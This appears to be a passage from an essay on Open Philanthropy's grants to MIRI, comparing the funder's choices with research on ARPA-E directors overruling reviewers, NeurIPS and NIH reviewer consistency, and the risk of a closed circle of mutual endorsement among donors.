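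The argument is less convincing as an explanation of the verdicts. People inside this network wrote several of the harshest assessments of MIRI, including Dewey's essay and the internal reviews. Shared assumptions may have led all of them to take AI risk seriously, but they still disagreed about whether MIRI's mathematics would reduce it. Studying the community's habits can show why its members trust each other's judgment, but testing whether that trust is misplaced would require comparing their judgments with those of equally qualified outsiders.

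### Other funders that overrule their referees

Like Open Philanthropy, other funders sometimes depart from their referees' advice. ARPA-E, the US agency that funds high-risk energy technology, collects outside reviews but lets its programme directors choose which proposals to recommend. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to compare reviewers' scores with directors' choices. They found that directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. As a result, the agency funded more uncertain and more creative ideas than it would have by ranking the average scores.

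A director looking for a rare large success may prefer a proposal that three reviewers score 5, 2 and 1 out of five to one they score 3, 3 and 3. The second has the higher average, but one informed person sees something exceptional in the first. The 2017 grant to MIRI follows this logic closely, since most of the advisers remained sceptical but one outstanding researcher was enthusiastic.

The 2016 grant fits the comparison with ARPA-E less well, because the referees had broadly agreed that most of the papers were unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy gave the money largely for reasons outside the papers. ARPA-E's directors also work under different conditions than Open Philanthropy's staff did. They usually serve for about three years, and they choose among many competing proposals for defined projects with technical milestones. The agency can stop a project that misses its milestones. MIRI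 had no direct competitor and received general support without milestones. ARPA-E's preference for disputed proposals matches its mission, but that does not prove that those proposals turn out better.

Research on peer review gives a funder some reason to use its own judgment, because referees often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them. Each accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so more than half of the papers one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, later found that reviewers' scores did not predict how often other researchers cited the accepted papers.

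Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement about grants in a 2018 study, in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. But the agency had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were choosing among good proposals, which is much harder than separating good from bad.

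Danielle Li and Leila Agha found stronger support for referees' judgment in a larger study, which covered more than 130,000 grants that the same agency had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led, on average, to 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. Panels can therefore predict success to some extent, at least in an established science and over thousands of grants.

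If individual referees are this inconsistent, a funder should not let two reports on one paper decide its opinion of an organisation, and a single glowing review is a weak basis for a large grant, even from an outstanding researcher. The comparison cannot show whether either set of reviewers was right about MIRI. Citations measure how useful other researchers find a result, but MIRI wanted to make a future technology less dangerous, and nobody has a comparable measure of that.

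### A public check or a closed circle

Open Philanthropy's published reasoning was arguably a stricter test than ordinary peer review. Outsiders seldom learn that a journal has rejected a paper, and they usually can't see the reports or the editor's reasons when it accepts one. Here, anyone could read nine reports and MIRI's replies, and people checked them. Donors disputed the verdict, a reviewer corrected their misreadings, and Hoskin used the disclosures to criticise the funder. A credential published with the objections to it is more useful to a donor than an entry in a list of publications.

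The less flattering view is that a small group of people vouched for each other. Friends and former colleagues investigated the grant, recommended MIRI to other donors, and then appeared in its appeals as external endorsers. The funder's rule of paying only half of a budget was meant to guard against dependence. It does so if the other donors decide independently, because MIRI then has to convince two separate groups. If the funder guides those donors, it in effect decides the whole budget.

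The donors of 2016 mostly made up their own minds. They had a long document to argue with, and several knew enough to do so. Later donors had less information, and in 2020 they had only a committee's averaged votes. Good Ventures' funding stayed at about half of MIRI's budget because Ben Delo was supposed to pay part of the 2020 grant, but the same votes determined his share too.
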